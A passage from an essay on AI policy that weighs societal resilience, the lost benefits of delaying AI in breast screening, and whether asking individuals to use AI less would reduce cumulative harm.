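Resilience is particularly weak against cumulative harm because AI use may be wearing down the capacity to recover. The 2026 essay recommends bug bounties as one way to strengthen computer security, but by then curl had closed its bounty scheme because AI-written reports were taking up its maintainers' time. Likewise, a society that relies on experts to catch AI's mistakes needs people to keep becoming experts. In such cases, resilience may depend on limiting AI use.

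Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested little in resilience. They explain that building it takes money, laws and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. *AI is not normal technology* disputes their wider view that AI will behave like earlier inventions. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't prove AI will keep following the earlier pattern. If change speeds up, a society that depends on adapting may have less time than it planned for.

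### The cost of holding back

Any rule that prevents some harmful uses will probably also prevent some good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost when policies restrict AI access. That is fair for AI as a whole, but researchers can estimate the losses for a particular use. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that breast screening supported by AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. In the earlier breast-screening example, half of the centres waited two years for AI. If those centres screen 50,000 women a year, at the Swedish rates they would find about 140 fewer cancers over the two years than with AI. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, and others would be found later, but a few women could die because of the delay.

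That doesn't settle whether the health service should wait. If it has too little equipment or staff to introduce AI everywhere at once, half of the centres would have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lot would do patients no extra harm. If it could equip them all now, it has to weigh the cancers missed by waiting against the risk of finding out too late that its doctors have lost a skill. It could also let every centre use AI and require doctors to practise regularly without it. This would avoid missing those cancers, but would leave no centres without AI for comparison.

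### Should users simply use less?

If governments asked people to use AI more sparingly instead of regulating anyone, the harm would hardly fall unless very many people complied. England's leaflets and posters about antibiotics, for example, had no detectable effect. Users seldom know how their choices add up, and many cannot easily cut back because an employer expects the faster work. Those who did comply would lose the most, as in the first worked example, where a deployer that abstained alone ended up worse off than all the others.

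The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that blaming individuals can also protect the companies and rules behind a problem. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found some experimental support for this worry. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

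Individual restraint can still make sense for other reasons. A student who asks for a hint instead of the answer gets most of the benefit personally, and a senior doctor who practises without AI may influence a whole department. But anyone who asks users to hold back should also tell them that it will change little unless most people do the same.
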